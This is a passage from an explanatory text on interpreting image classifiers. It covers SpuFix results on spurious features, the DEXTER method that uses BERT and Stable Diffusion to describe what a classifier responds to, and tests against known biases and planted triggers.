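|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 0.912 | 0.914 |

SpuFix clearly reduced the robust network's false alarms, so the components contribute to them, but it did not eliminate them. It also lowered the network's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The gains for the other networks were small, perhaps because SpuFix has to find matching directions in their features and may find them only approximately.

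The robust network scored low partly because the researchers chose the photographs by ranking them with that network's own components. Extra classes can explain why networks trained on larger collections scored better. The larger ImageNet collection has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for telling a feeder from a hummingbird. Even so, some classes, such as "flagpole", remained strongly affected.

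### Letting a language model describe the pictures

Checking ten components for each of 1,000 classes took 13 hours, and larger searches would take much longer. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, automated both the pictures and their description. Their method needs the classifier but no photographs:

1. A language model, BERT, fills in the missing words of a sentence such as "a picture of a ___".
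2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence, and the classifier computes the probability of the chosen class.
3. The program adjusts a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words, so that later pictures get a higher probability. It also remembers which words have worked well on average and favours them, because the signal from the classifier alone is too weak.
4. Another model writes captions for the successful pictures, and a vision-language model uses the captions to write a report on what the classifier seems to respond to, including possible biases.

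DEXTER builds on DiffExplainer, but its prompts consist of real words, which are themselves a clue to what the classifier responds to.

The researchers asked 100 people online to compare the pictures with heat maps of what matters to a classifier for each class. Participants could say that a picture resembled the highlighted content in shape, texture or colour, that the two were similar in meaning or context, or that they saw no similarity. DEXTER did better on meaning and context and received "no similarity" answers less often, while DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour. This is a weaker test than finding a planted trigger, since people only judged whether two images were alike, and the heat maps may be unreliable.

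To test the search for biases, Carnemolla and colleagues used collections such as Waterbirds, in which bird species tend to appear against either a land or a water background. As with a trojan, the expected fault is known in advance, so one can check whether the method finds it. They tested the written reports on face classifiers, using FairFaces, a collection of over 100,000 photographs balanced across seven demographic groups. They report that DEXTER described class-level biases better than earlier methods.

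A written report can contain errors from several sources. For example, Stable Diffusion may add a feeder to a picture of a hummingbird because the two often appear together, and the model that writes the report may then present the feeder as something the classifier relies on. The remedy, which Neuhaus and colleagues used, is to run the classifier on photographs of feeders without birds.

Words can also leave things out. Zhou and colleagues argue that a text prompt is an information bottleneck, because a visual pattern that words cannot express cannot reach the image generator. DEXTER is limited further, to words in the vocabularies of both BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It could easily name a bird feeder, but it would probably have difficulty describing the particular surface of water that made a classifier predict a great white shark.

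Automatic readers can also misread a picture that shows the right thing. In the experiments with 12 planted triggers, Casper and colleagues had CLIP answer the same multiple-choice questions as the human participants, and CLIP did worse. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may well do better. The same 12 triggers would be a good test, because researchers could compare a model's description of each picture with the planted trigger.
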